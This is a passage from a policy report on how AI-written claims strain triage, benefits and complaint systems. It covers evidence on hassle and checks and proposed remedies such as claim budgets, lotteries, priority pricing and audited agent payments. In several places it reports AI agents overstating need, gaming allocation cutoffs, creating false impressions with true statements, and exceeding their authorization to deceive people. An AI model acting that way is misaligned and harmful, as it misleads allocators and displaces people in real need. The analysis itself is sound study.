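| No check | 100 | 450 | 18% | 0 | 18 |
| Original check | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 | 50 |
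| Same check, better false evidence | 90 | 270 | 25% | 10 | 25 |
| Stricter check | 60 | 60 | 50% | 40 | 50 |

The last column assumes that the practice has 100 same-day slots and picks at random among the claims it accepts. By that measure the stricter check succeeds, doubling the number of urgent people who get a slot from 25 to 50. But it also changes who misses out. Under the original check, 90 of the urgent people had a 56% chance of a slot, so most of those who missed out had lost the random draw. Under the stricter one, 60 have an 83% chance and the other 40 have none, even if the practice repeats the draw.

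A disability benefit has no fixed number of slots and goes to everyone who qualifies, so a stricter standard doesn't help the people who still pass. It saves the money that would have gone to 210 overstated claims, but leaves 30 more people in real need without the benefit.

The practice might not find a standard this good. Suppose the strength of people's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for true claims and one for overstated claims. Suppose also that agents have brought the curves so close together that a check passing 90% of true claims also passes 60% of overstated ones. The practice would then have to turn away about 66 of the 100 urgent people to get back to one half.

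### Who has no proof to hand

Suppose 50 of the 100 urgent people have recent medical records, a charged phone and a capable agent, and the other 50 don't. The original check might pass 95% of the first group and 85% of the second, and the stricter check 85% and 35%. The overall pass rates are still 90% and 60%. But of the 30 extra people whom the stricter check turns away, 25 come from the group with less proof. (These numbers are invented, but any check that relies on documents will tend to work this way.)

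Severe illness can prevent people from gathering proof. Someone whose leg went numb last night has no scan to attach, and someone in severe pain may not manage to fill in a second form. A poor patient may lose a day's pay waiting for the practice to ring, and people who have just fled their home or country may have left their papers behind.

A capable agent also helps honest patients, for example by finding last year's discharge letter in an inbox and attaching it in seconds. But Schmitz and colleagues point out that the most capable agents are paid services. If most claims begin to include supporting documents, a doctor may become suspicious of claims without them, even though nobody attached anything a year earlier.

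Gathering proof also takes time. Waiting for a doctor's letter could kill a patient with a torn aorta, even if the practice then accepts the claim. The practice's records would show only that it had checked and accepted a true claim.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) used randomized and natural experiments to study stricter biometric ID requirements in India's largest social protection program. The requirements demanded proof of identity rather than need. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms. Biometric data are much harder to fake than a letter, so even a check that is hard to fool can shut out many honest people.

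### People who give up before anyone checks

Some people in need see what an office demands and never apply. They don't appear in its count of refusals, so their number is hard to measure, but economists have been able to do so by studying closures of local offices in the United States.

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people with severe disabilities. Its local offices help people apply and often collect their medical records, but examiners elsewhere decide who qualifies. Closing an office therefore makes applying harder without changing the medical standard. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) compared areas whose nearest office closed with areas that lost theirs at least two years later.

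After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%, so the extra hassle disproportionately deterred people who qualified. In a typical postal area, the closure led to 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards per quarter. This means roughly 80% of the people it deterred would have received benefits, compared with about 55% of all applicants.

Deshpande and Li sorted applicants into four levels of severity by how their claims ended.

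| Severity | Outcome of the claim | Fall in applications | People deterred, for every 10 at low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Never approved | 5% | 10 |
| Medium | Refused at first, approved on appeal | 34% | 20 |
| High | Approved at once, recovery possible | 17% | 14 |
| Very high | Approved at once, no recovery expected | 3% | 0.4 |

The hassle most deterred people who would have been refused at first and then won on appeal. They met the program's own standard of need, but their need was evidently hard to prove. The hassle hardly deterred people with no valid claim, whom a filter should screen out.

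The most severely disabled people hardly changed their behavior either, which counts against the idea that the sickest always suffer most from paperwork. Relatives or hospital staff may have helped them, although that is a guess. A disability claim takes months, so we can't infer from this result how someone who fell ill an hour ago would cope with a demanding form.

Closures reduced applications by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. Applications also fell more among people who had earned the least before applying. The number of applicants with a representative rose by 26%, though only about one in 20 had one to begin with. AI agents could do some of a representative's work for many more people, so they might undo part of the harm that closures cause.

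Deshpande and Li estimate that crowding at the neighboring offices explains 54% of the drop and longer drives only 4%, with the rest due to other burdens of switching offices. Visitors waited only about five minutes longer, and offices took 3.4 days longer to process a claim. Yet even in areas that had always relied on those neighboring offices, applications fell by 4.6% and the number of recipients by 9.3%. A surge in claims written by agents would also make offices busier, so it might drive away people in real need even if the office asked for no extra proof.

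Whether the closures did more harm than good depends on who ought to receive benefits. Deshpande and Li calculate that, by the government's own standard, the harm to society was 5.4 times the benefit. If only the most severely disabled deserve help, the closures did more good than harm, because they saved money and deterred almost nobody in that group.

### When hassle sorts people well

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, made the classic case that friction can direct help to the people who value it most. In an article on such "ordeals", Eyal and Herlitz quote an example in which one eligible person would gain 100 units of benefit from a transfer and another only 10. If the application procedure reduces each person's benefit by 11 units, only the first will apply. The office doesn't have to check anything, but the effort is pure waste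 for the applicant.

Demanding more proof helps direct aid to needy people only if the burden is no heavier for them than for others. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's account, people who could earn more lose more by spending time on an application, so they don't apply. Deshpande and Li show that the same model can give the opposite result if the burden is mental effort, which may be harder for the people the program is meant to help. The closures of American Social Security offices fit this version better, since the least educated people dropped out most.

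A field experiment in Indonesia fits the original argument. In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) randomly varied how 400 villages enrolled families in a program that paid poor families about $130 a year for six years. In half of the villages, officials listed families who might be poor, visited them and enrolled those who passed an asset test, which considered things like whether they owned a motorbike and how big their house was. In the other half, families had to travel a few kilometers to a registration site and wait in line before taking the same test.

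Families who received money in the application villages were poorer, consuming 21% less per person than recipients in the other villages. The poorest families were twice as likely to receive money there, perhaps partly because applying gave a chance to families officials had overlooked. But the hassle still kept some of the poorest out, as only about 60% of them applied.

Making the journey longer reduced the number of applicants but deterred rich and poor families in roughly equal proportions, so it didn't improve the sorting. Alatas and colleagues conclude that richer families had stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the asset test, and even a small hassle isn't worthwhile for someone with little chance of success.

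Suppose the money is worth 100 units to any family and the hassle of applying takes away 10. A poor family with a 40% chance of passing the test can expect to gain 40 units before the hassle, so it applies. A richer family with a 5% chance can expect only 5, so it doesn't. An AI agent could change the richer family's decision by taking over most of the hassle, or by making the family look poorer and so raising its chance of passing. Making the family look poorer would be difficult in Indonesia, where officials looked at people's houses, but much easier on a form that nobody checks against other evidence. The small hassle deterred richer families in Indonesia because a fairly reliable check came after it.

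An agent also changes the result in the example where help is worth 100 units to one person and 10 to another. If an agent takes over nine tenths of the procedure for each of them, the burden falls from 11 units to 1.1, and both apply. The office could respond by making the procedure ten times as burdensome. A person with an agent would again bear 11 units, so someone who would gain only 10 would stay away. But a person without an agent would face 110 units and would give up even if the help was worth 100, while someone with an agent would still apply for help worth only 12.

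Health systems already place some ordeals on intermediaries. Zeckhauser's example is the elaborate forms that doctors must complete before expensive procedures. Doctors have limited time and many patients, so they have reason to fill in the form only for patients who need the procedure, whereas an AI agent can complete it for every patient who asks.

AI agents can't yet sit in a waiting room for someone, so an allocator might require people to come in person instead of submitting paperwork. But some of the people who value an urgent appointment most are also the least able to travel.

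### How governments have responded so far

Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions, the broadest evidence on what offices do when AI makes claiming easier. They found the cases by having language models search 13 areas of government in 12 countries, including Brazil, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The models suggested 2,288 services, then gathered evidence on most of them, and a human reviewer made the final decision on each case.

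Each case had to have a plausible way for AI to make that particular claim easier, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and an official or reputable outside source that blamed AI for the change. Fewer than one in 20 of the suggested services met all three conditions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and the other 26 relied only on outside sources.

Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to show that AI caused the surges. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT came out. They searched only for surges, so we can't estimate from their data what share of services are affected. They probably also missed some cases, because AI-written text is easy to notice in a long letter but much harder in short answers on a structured form. A triage service that uses a short form could receive many claims from agents without anyone attributing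 them to AI.

The collection mainly provides evidence about the length and volume of requests. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long. Several of these courts attribute most of a 55% rise in court cases in 2025 to AI. People there now contest refusals more often because it is easy, but there is no sign that their chances of winning have improved.

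Most cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith, who believed what they sent or had at least some grounds for it. The exceptions include people in Brazil who tried to get temporary disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organized campaigns that challenged American voters' registrations in bulk. A response designed for the Brazilian forgers would therefore be a poor fit for most of the other cases.

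Governments had explicitly responded in 56% of the cases, often just by publishing advice on how to use AI. In 21 cases (25%) they introduced AI tools, for example to sort comments on British planning proposals or to detect fake certificates in Brazil. A detector can also accept fakes or reject genuine certificates, and a patient whose genuine certificate is rejected may have no other.

In 14 cases (17%) governments added friction. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, which members of the public use to obtain official records. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from commenting on a proposal. In 13 cases (15%) governments made small changes to the design of the service, such as a South Korean tool for checking whether a case number is genuine.

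Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to become the default because an office can introduce it quickly, while a proper redesign may take years. They warn that friction deters poorer people and those with weaker digital skills. They think the responses so far seem to work, but they didn't measure this. A fall in requests would be weak evidence of success, because applications also fell after the American office closures, and most of the people who stayed away would have qualified.

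### Complaints written with AI in Britain

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that AI-written complaints were overwhelming British public bodies. According to *AI clog* (2026), Media Drum World's summary of the report, a caseworker for a Labour MP said that half of her office's emails now involve AI. The head of an association of council lawyers said that complaints to councils about issues such as missed bin collections and social care used to be about two pages long and are now mostly about ten times that length. Councils receive no extra money for reading them.

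Some of the letters are exaggerated as well as long. The lawyers' representative said that chatbots tend to turn a grumble into a legal claim, and an adviser to employers described letters that inflate minor incidents into serious offenses. The senders may not have intended this. Many of the letters also leave out what the writer wants, which an employer or council needs to know before it can fix the problem.

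Demand has risen, but the figures can't show how much of the increase is due to AI. *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026) reports that central government bodies received 94,526 information requests in 2025, a record and 14% more than the year before. Individual claims to employment tribunals rose by 28% in a year, to 14,000 between April and June 2026. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen complaints bodies and found a broad increase. None of the bodies seemed to have formally analyzed AI's role. Rosenbaum calls the evidence for it circumstantial but would be surprised if AI played no part.

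Long queues affect everyone who complains, including people who write short, honest complaints by hand. The ombudsman for public services in Wales received a record 3,500 formal complaints in a year, up 10%, and told a committee in October 2025 that staff now had to queue new cases. Haines's *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints* reports that her legal director blamed AI tools for part of the increase. The office's average investigation time had still fallen to 53 weeks, so the strain hadn't slowed every stage.

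Public bodies are considering replacing open text boxes with word limits and template forms, according to TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. A template could help people who don't know what to include, but a strict word limit would be harder on someone with a complicated problem, such as a disabled tenant in a dispute with both a landlord and the council.

### Distrust of everyone who writes a certain way

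Councils recognize AI-written complaints by their length, bullet points and stock phrases, but none of these indicates whether a complaint is true. A council that treats them as warning signs penalizes everyone whose complaint looks AI-written.

Suppose a council receives 1,000 complaints, 400 of them written with AI. If 30% of those 400 overstate the problem, the council might reasonably consider them less reliable than the rest. But if it sends all 400 to a slower queue, it delays 280 honest people to slow down 120 who overstated. Some of the 280 may start to exaggerate because plain claims no longer get attention.

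A slower queue for complaints that look AI-written may delay the people who most need help with writing. Rosenbaum notes that, judging by American experience, AI may be especially useful to complainants who are less proficient in English. These complainants are also less likely to notice that a chatbot has made their complaint sound more serious than it is. A fluent writer can avoid the slower queue by deleting the bullet points and stock phrases.

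British councils differ in how they treat AI-assisted complaints. Barnet Council's *Using AI to help you with your complaint* warns that these may take longer than the published timetable, and that the council may ask for a shorter version of any complaint that is too long or unclear. Bradford Council's *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint* warns that AI can exaggerate and asks people to use their own words where possible, but promises to treat all complaints equally however people write them. Barnet's extra time may only reflect how long these complaints take to read, but a person who can't write a clear complaint without AI may still wait longer there.

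The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates access to official records, tells public bodies to judge the request, not the tool used to write it. In its May 2026 guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the ICO says a request isn't invalid just because AI wrote it or because it cites a nonexistent legal case. Staff can politely correct the error, ask what the person wants and help narrow a request that is too broad. They can consider refusing a request that would be excessively burdensome, repeats an earlier one or is intended only to disrupt their work.

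Asking people to clarify unclear requests protects honest people who use AI badly, but it takes staff time. A triage doctor with 300 forms to read can't write back about each unclear one as an information office can, and a patient with a compressed nerve may not be able to wait for the reply.

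## Ways to make urgent claims informative again

Checks and follow-up questions sort true claims from false ones after the claims arrive. An allocator can also try to reduce the number of false claims by changing what people gain from claiming urgency or by getting agents to report need accurately.

### A limited number of urgent claims

Suppose a medical practice lets each patient mark one of their next ten requests as urgent, and accepts the mark without checking it. Each request has a 10% chance of being truly urgent. A same-day appointment is worth 10 points to a patient with an urgent need and 1 point to anyone else.

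A patient with a sore back on the ninth request would gain 1 point by using the claim now. Saving it is worth 1.9 points on average, because the tenth request has a 10% chance of being worth 10 points and a 90% chance of being worth 1. The patient therefore saves it, and the reason to wait is even stronger earlier in the series. A patient will use the claim on a minor problem only if it is still unused at the tenth request.

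About 65% of patients have at least one urgent need in ten requests and use their one urgent claim on the first. The other 35% use it on something minor. About 65% of urgent claims are therefore for urgent needs, compared with 10% if everyone marked every request as urgent.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove that this idea works for a wide range of group decisions. In their simplest example, two people vote on a proposal, and each cares about the result either mildly or strongly. Both would say they cared strongly if there were only one vote, but with two votes, the organizer can let each person mark only one as important. They then have no reason to lie about which vote they care about more. Robert Townsend had used a similar limit in 1982 on how many times a person with an unsteady income could report a bad spell to a partner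 who shared the risk.

The general version requires people to report each level of need about as often as it is expected to occur. As the number of decisions grows, the share of false reports shrinks toward zero. A 2022 comment by Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel corrected a bound in the paper, but the theorem stands. Two of the paper's other results matter if agents write the claims. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that people who are as truthful as the budget allows do almost as well as intended, whatever everyone else does, and that groups that coordinate their lies gain almost nothing in the long run. If an update made a popular model more alarmist, its users would still have only one urgent claim each.

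The weakness is that urgent needs aren't spread evenly across requests. In the example, 26% of patients have two or more urgent needs in ten requests. One of them might use the claim for a compressed nerve in March and develop chest pain in June, when the form no longer accepts an urgent claim. 35% of truly urgent requests arrive after the patient has used the claim. That share would fall to 12% with ten claims per hundred requests, and to 4% with a hundred per thousand, but few patients will send their doctor a hundred requests.

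An equal budget is also unfair to people who are ill more often. Someone with heart failure might need to mark three claims in ten as urgent. If the practice gave extra urgent claims for certain diagnoses, agents would have a reason to exaggerate the diagnosis instead. Jackson and Sonnenschein's proof also assumes that each need arises independently, but one medical emergency often makes another more likely.

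The practice could let patients make urgent claims beyond their budget if they passed a check. But a patient who knew that a real emergency would always get through would have less reason to save the free claim, and might use it for the first minor complaint, such as a sore back. To discourage this, the check would have to be slower or more trouble than the free claim, which is a drawback in an emergency.

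Budgets suit claimants who make many requests, such as a care home or a hospital department that refers patients to another department. A developer could have one budget for all its users, much as Harvard's cap limits A's for a whole course. With a thousand requests, the number of emergencies would usually be close to the number of urgent claims the budget allows, except during an epidemic. The developer would then have to choose among its own users, which is the allocator's job.

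### A lottery near the cutoff

A strict cutoff encourages exaggeration because one extra point of reported need can decide whether a patient gets a slot. In *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, Li and Qiu (2026) study what happens when the allocator makes the cutoff less abrupt. In their model, each point of exaggeration takes a fixed amount of effort or other resources from the claimant, while understating takes none. The allocator wants to serve the neediest people but also cares about the resources claimants use to exaggerate.

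Suppose a practice has 50 slots for 100 patients, whose needs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each point of exaggeration takes effort worth 5% of a slot. If the practice serves the 50 highest claims, a patient with a need of 49 could get in by claiming 51. Patients with needs above 50 then have to claim more to stay ahead, until getting a slot takes a claim of 70. At that level, a patient with a need of 50 puts in effort worth the whole slot, and anyone with a lower need would have to put in more than the slot is worth. The 50 patients with the greatest need get the slots, but those with needs between 50 and 70 all claim 70, and together they waste effort worth ten slots.

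Now suppose the practice holds a lottery for claims between 40 and 60. The chance of a slot rises by 5 percentage points for each point of reported need, from zero at 40 to 100% at 60. Exaggerating by one point gains a patient 5% of a slot but also loses them the equivalent of 5% of a slot, so nobody has a reason to do it. A narrower lottery would remove only some exaggeration but make fewer mistakes.

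| Rule | Who exaggerates | Effort wasted, in slots | Slots that go to needs below 50 | Total need served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cutoff | Needs of 50 to 70 | 10 | 0 | 3,750 |
| Lottery from 42.5 to 52.5 | Needs of 52.5 to 62.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3,745 |
| Lottery from 40 to 60 | Nobody | 0 | 2.5 | 3,733 |

The wide lottery ends all exaggeration and reduces the need served by less than half of one percent. The reduction is small because the lottery affects only patients near the cutoff, whose needs are similar.

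The narrow lottery shows all three ranges that Li and Qiu describe. In the "no-tension" range, the allocator can go strictly by need without tempting anyone to exaggerate. This range covers people below 42.5, who have no realistic chance of a slot, and people above 62.5, who are sure of one. In the "no-effort" range, from 42.5 to 52.5, the lottery removes the reason to exaggerate. In the "efficient" range, from 52.5 to 62.5, the allocator gives everyone a slot but tolerates exaggeration, because patients must claim 62.5 to be sure of getting one. Li and Qiu prove that the allocator should either remove the reason to exaggerate in a given range or accept the exaggeration there, and should never use a lottery to reduce it partway.

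Which lottery is better depends on how the practice weighs wasted effort against need served. With these numbers, the narrow lottery is best if wasting a slot's worth of effort is as bad as serving 2.5 fewer points of need, and the wide one is best if it is as bad as serving 10 fewer.

Lotteries work less well as exaggerating gets easier. If agents halved the effort it takes, to the equivalent of 2.5% of a slot per point, the wide lottery would have to run from 30 to 70. Five slots would then go to patients below 50, and the loss of served need would rise from 17 points to 67. If exaggerating took no effort, only a lottery that gave everyone the same chance would remove the reason to do it.

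Li and Qiu also assume that exaggerating is equally hard for everyone, and leave open whether a lottery is still best when it is easier for some people. If exaggerating by one point takes effort worth 5% of a slot to people who type their own forms but only 1% to people with agents, a lottery designed for the first group would still reward the second group for exaggerating.

A lottery is risky in an emergency because a patient who needs care immediately can lose the draw. Under the wide lottery, a patient with a need of 55 has a 75% chance of a slot. That may be acceptable if losing means coming back tomorrow, but not if 55 stands for a compressed nerve. The danger grows when slots are scarce. With only ten slots for the 100 patients, the same lottery would cover needs from 80 to 100 and would sometimes turn away people among the ten neediest. A practice could more safely use a lottery to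 decide which routine patients get the appointments left over at the end of the day.

### Charging for priority

Many businesses would charge people who want to go first. The price can be set so that only those with urgent needs choose to pay. In the model clinic with one doctor and two lines, an ordinary patient would save about 49 minutes by joining the urgent line when everyone else is honest. Suppose an ordinary patient would pay 10 cents to avoid each minute of waiting, and an urgent patient would pay $1. Joining the urgent line would then be worth $4.95 to an ordinary patient and $49.45 to an urgent one, so only urgent patients would choose to pay a fee between those amounts.

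A patient who joins the urgent line adds a total of 49 minutes to other people's waits. Most of that delay falls on ordinary patients and some on urgent ones, so it does $5.43 worth of harm. If the clinic charges $5.43 to join the urgent line, it doesn't have to check anybody's symptoms, because urgent patients will pay and ordinary patients, who would gain less than $5.43, will stay in the ordinary line.

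Economists Haim Mendelson and Seungjin Whang proposed a pricing scheme for priority queues in 1990. *Strategic Bidding in an Accumulating Priority Queue* (Haviv and Ravner, 2016) describes it as incentive compatible, meaning that customers do best by choosing the priority that matches their true type.

Letting people decide how much to pay for priority can cost them money without changing the order in which they are seen. Haviv and Ravner study an accumulating priority queue, in which customers pay to gain priority faster. If all customers are equally impatient, they all pay the same amount and the doctor sees them in order of arrival. With the clinic's figures for ordinary patients, each would pay $4.50 on top of a 50-minute wait. The clinic could spend that money on staff, whereas effort spent on exaggerating is lost.

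Prices sort people by what they are willing to pay, which reflects wealth as well as need. An ordinary patient rich enough to value a minute at 20 cents would pay up to almost $10 to go first, and so would buy priority for a sore back. An urgent patient to whom each dollar matters ten times as much as it does to most people would pay at most $4.95, and so would stay in the ordinary line with a compressed nerve. The clinic would see fewer urgent claims and might believe the price was working.

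A fee doesn't stop all false claims either, as Thami's appointment game showed. The clinic could refund patients whose cases turn out to be urgent, but those patients would still need the money in advance, and people who were sincerely mistaken would lose it.

### Paying agents to report accurately

When six AI agents competed for a coordinator's attention, rewarding accuracy wasn't enough to stop them from exaggerating. Zhou and colleagues therefore designed a payment scheme that rewards accuracy, cancels the benefit of being chosen, and charges agents for displacing others.

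Suppose an agent believes there is a 40% chance that its documents are relevant, but reports 46% to be chosen over a rival that reported 45%. Being chosen is worth 1 point to the agent, and the scheme deducts that point. It deducts another 0.45 points for the contribution the rival was expected to make. It adds 1 point if the documents turn out to be relevant, which the agent expects to add 0.40 points on average. The exaggeration also lowers the agent's accuracy score by 0.0036. In total, the agent expects to lose about 0.054 points by exaggerating.

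An agent that believed the chance was 50% would pay the same 0.45 and expect 0.50 back, so it would gain by displacing the rival. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest report is an agent's single best choice whatever the others report.

The coordinator can check a random sample of results instead of all of them. If it checks 30%, for example, it divides the payments that depend on a check by 0.3, which keeps the average payment the same. The checks must also cover agents that weren't chosen, and the chance of a check can't depend on the report. Fewer checks make the payments more erratic. When the coordinator checked only 10% of results, more than half of the rounds had no check, and the variance of the payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full checking.

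The researchers tested the scheme on the same mix of language models. A tool listed the expected payoff of each possible report, but the model chose which one to make. When agents were scored only for accuracy, 75.3% of those that could gain by crossing the cutoff did so. Under the full scheme, 0.8% did.

A simpler scheme, which cancels the benefit and rewards accuracy but doesn't charge for displacing others, reduced crossing to 2.1%. Under this scheme, the coordinator made exactly the same selection as it would have with honest reports in 92.5% of queries, compared with 85.5% under the full scheme. The charge is more useful when agents miscalculate. In a replay where software chose the reports using slightly wrong payoffs, 18.6% of errors changed the selection without the charge, compared with 11.2% with it.

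In another replay, which comes closer to triage, six specialist agents investigated each of 50 database failures and competed to have two of their diagnoses passed on. The selected pair met the test's standard for success 63% of the time with only an accuracy score and 91% of the time with the full scheme. Software again picked the most profitable reports, so these figures show how the rules work rather than how language models behave unaided.

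The guarantee depends on conditions that wouldn't hold for a patient's agent. The coordinator must know exactly how much the agent benefits from being chosen and be able to take that benefit away. Agents must care only about their average payoff in the current round, and they can't collude. Even a small error in the assumed benefit can make exaggeration worthwhile again near the cutoff. When the assumed benefit was off by 5%, the scheme made the same selection as honest reports in only 46.5% of cases.

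A clinic doesn't know what a same-day appointment is worth to a frightened patient. To cancel that benefit, it would have to charge the patient the full value of being seen, which would be far more objectionable than a $5 fee. The curl project withdrew its reward, but a clinic can't. The scheme is better suited to agents that work for one organization, such as a hospital's AI systems that compete for a specialist's attention. The hospital can give them points instead of money and decide what the points are worth.

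### Rules against misleading claims

Developers could instead build agents that don't overstate, even when overstating would help their users. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes holding AI systems to a higher standard of truthfulness than people. It distinguishes truthfulness (saying only what is true) from honesty (saying only what one believes). If developers rewarded agents for getting appointments but penalized only dishonesty, an agent might learn to believe that every numb foot was serious. It could then pass a test for honesty while misleading the doctor.

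Because no system can be right about everything, Evans and colleagues suggest a ban on "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have recognized as too likely to be false. An agent that reports crushing chest pain for a patient who has mentioned only a sore back breaks the rule, whether it meant to deceive or was careless. An agent doesn't break the rule by passing on a patient's convincing lie, but the patient has had to tell that lie personally, which restores some of the deterrent to lying that agents remove.

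The sleeping foot is a harder case. "Back pain, with numbness in one foot" was literally true, so a ban on false statements wouldn't cover it. The ban would also have to include true statements that create a false impression, which are harder to judge.

Evans and colleagues give several reasons for being stricter about lying with AI than with people. An employee who lies for a company may be personally liable, but nobody can hold an AI system responsible in the same way. A single system can also mislead millions of people. A strict rule may do less harm when applied to AI, because an AI system's freedom to lie matters less and its statements are easier to monitor. Certification bodies could test systems before release, and adjudication bodies could rule on disputed statements afterward.

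Evans and colleagues also warn that political interests could capture such bodies, or that the bodies could entrench the accepted view of what is true. In medicine, a patient with a poorly understood illness might find that no certified agent would describe it as serious. They therefore want the rules to target flagrant falsehoods and leave room for reasonable disagreement.

Some developers already publish rules for their models. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party when it negotiates on someone's behalf, but without representing that party's interests. Anthropic generally ranks ethical behavior, including honesty, above helpfulness when the two conflict. It lists being non-deceptive and non-manipulative under honesty, according to an excerpt in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Under these rules,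 an agent could argue for an appointment and put the patient's real symptoms in the first line, but it shouldn't use the sofa episode to suggest a compressed nerve.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates fixed rules from defaults, some of which users or developers can override. If honesty toward outsiders is only a default, a patient who wants a clinic appointment might be able to switch it off. The August 2026 revisions described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) include a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but nothing about what a model may tell a third party on a user's behalf.

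Agents may also fail to follow published rules. Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents exceeded their authorization in 19 of 122 test cases, including by attempting to deceive real people. Nobody appears to have tested whether an agent bound by either company's rules would describe a sore back accurately on a busy clinic's form.

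### When honesty costs the user a place

The main objection to honest agents is that they put their own users at a disadvantage. In the model clinic, when half of the non-urgent patients overstate, a patient with an honest agent waits 99 minutes instead of 10. An urgent patient can also lose out if the doctor assumes that everyone exaggerates and discounts an accurate description. Users might then switch to a pushier agent. They might also reasonably ask whether an agent that adds 89 minutes to their wait meets the duty of loyalty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose.

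One reply is that a developer sets the rule for many users, so its users also benefit from each other's honesty. The benefit depends on how many of the clinic's patients the developer serves. Suppose every patient claims urgency, and everyone waits 50 minutes. One developer then makes all its agents honest, while everyone else keeps overstating. A tenth of its users have truly urgent needs, and waiting harms them ten times as much as it harms the others.

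| Developer's share of patients | Wait for its urgent users | Wait for its other users | Change in total harm to its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 min | 276 min | +191% |
| 50% | 10 min | 99 min | +4% |
| 60% | 9 min | 85 min | −10% |
| 100% | 5.5 min | 55 min | −42% |

Honest reporting benefits a developer's users as a group only if the developer serves more than about 53% of the clinic's patients. A smaller developer would harm its users by reporting honestly on its own, but several could reach that share together if they adopted the same rule. Certification might help by showing each developer that the others were following the rule.

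Even when the group benefits, nine in ten of its users wait longer on a given day than they would if everybody overstated their need. The rule looks better over a lifetime, since most people will need urgent care at some point. But a user with a sore back who is choosing an agent this morning may not think that far ahead.

### Crediting agents for accurate claims

A clinic could reward honesty sooner by giving more weight to agents with a record of accurate claims. In the thousand-claimant example, only 18% of urgent claims are true if half of the non-urgent people overstate. If only 1% of one provider's non-urgent users overstate, 92% of its urgent claims are true. A doctor who knew which provider had written each form could act on that provider's claims immediately. Its truly urgent users would then have an advantage, instead of suffering for other people's exaggeration.

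The clinic could tell these providers apart with only a few checks. If it picked 20 urgent claims at random from each, about 18 of the honest provider's would be true, compared with about four of a typical provider's. Clinics could pool their results, which would help with small providers that write only a few forms for each clinic.

The record has to cover people who said they could wait as well as those who claimed urgency. Otherwise a provider could get a perfect record by claiming urgency only in the most obvious cases, leaving some of its urgent users under-triaged. The clinic would also have to keep checking, because a provider could build trust and then start exaggerating.

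The system would disadvantage those with no record, such as new providers and patients who type their own forms. A patient with a real emergency might also use an agent that the clinic has learned to distrust, and the clinic would then discount their claim as it does those of the agent's other users. The clinic could promise to use records only to move people up, but when slots are limited, moving one person up pushes someone else back.

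An allocator can keep such records only if it knows which agent wrote each claim. Agents usually present their users' own credentials, so Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend new credentials that would let a hospital portal confirm who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorized the agent to do. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on agent standards. In the initiative's first paper, NIST asks whether existing login and identity systems could be extended to agents.

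A draft bill that US Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 would go further by creating a public registry of trusted agent providers. Providers would qualify by meeting privacy and security standards, but the bill wouldn't require them to adopt NIST's identity standard once it exists. As of August 2026, the bill was still a discussion draft.

These plans would identify agents but would not record whether an agent's claims had been accurate. There seems to be no working allocator that gives an AI agent's claims more weight because of its provider's record. Genasci Smith and colleagues also prefer short-lived, single-task credentials to permanent identities, which protects users but makes a record harder to keep. A clinic could still attach the record to the company named in the credential, without tracking individual patients or agents.

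### Comparing the remedies

The remedies need different information and harm different people when they go wrong.

| Remedy | What the allocator must know | Who pays | How it can fail in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim budget | How often each person is likely to have an urgent need | People with more emergencies than expected | The patient has already used the claim |
| Lottery near the cutoff | How needs are distributed and how hard exaggerating is | People above the cutoff who lose the draw | A patient in danger loses the draw |
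| Price for priority | How much harm delay does to each type of patient | Everyone who claims urgency, with the heaviest burden on the poor | The patient can't afford to pay |
| Audited payments | The exact value of being chosen, and the truth of the claims it checks | Agents that displace others, and the allocator for checks and rewards | The allocator misjudges the benefit and picks the wrong claim |
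| Honest agents with a track record | Which provider wrote each claim, and whether its earlier claims were accurate | Users who lose priority, and developers who lose users | The doctor discounts a true claim from an unknown or distrusted source |

A practice could combine several of these methods, for example by using a lottery for leftover routine appointments and provider records for urgent claims. It would still need to let people in immediate danger get help without facing a budget, price or lottery. People who are not in danger will use that exception too if it gives them what they want, just as alarm companies have a reason to label ordinary alarms as panic alarms.

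As in the cheap-talk example, the exception is safest if it leads to something that people with minor problems don't want. Someone who wants a family doctor to look at a sore back this afternoon gains little from an answer that sends an ambulance. A form can therefore offer an ambulance to anyone who reports crushing chest pain, as long as it doesn't also offer them the same-day slot. But some people with minor problems will still accept the ambulance, and the emergency department will then have to separate them from the urgent cases.
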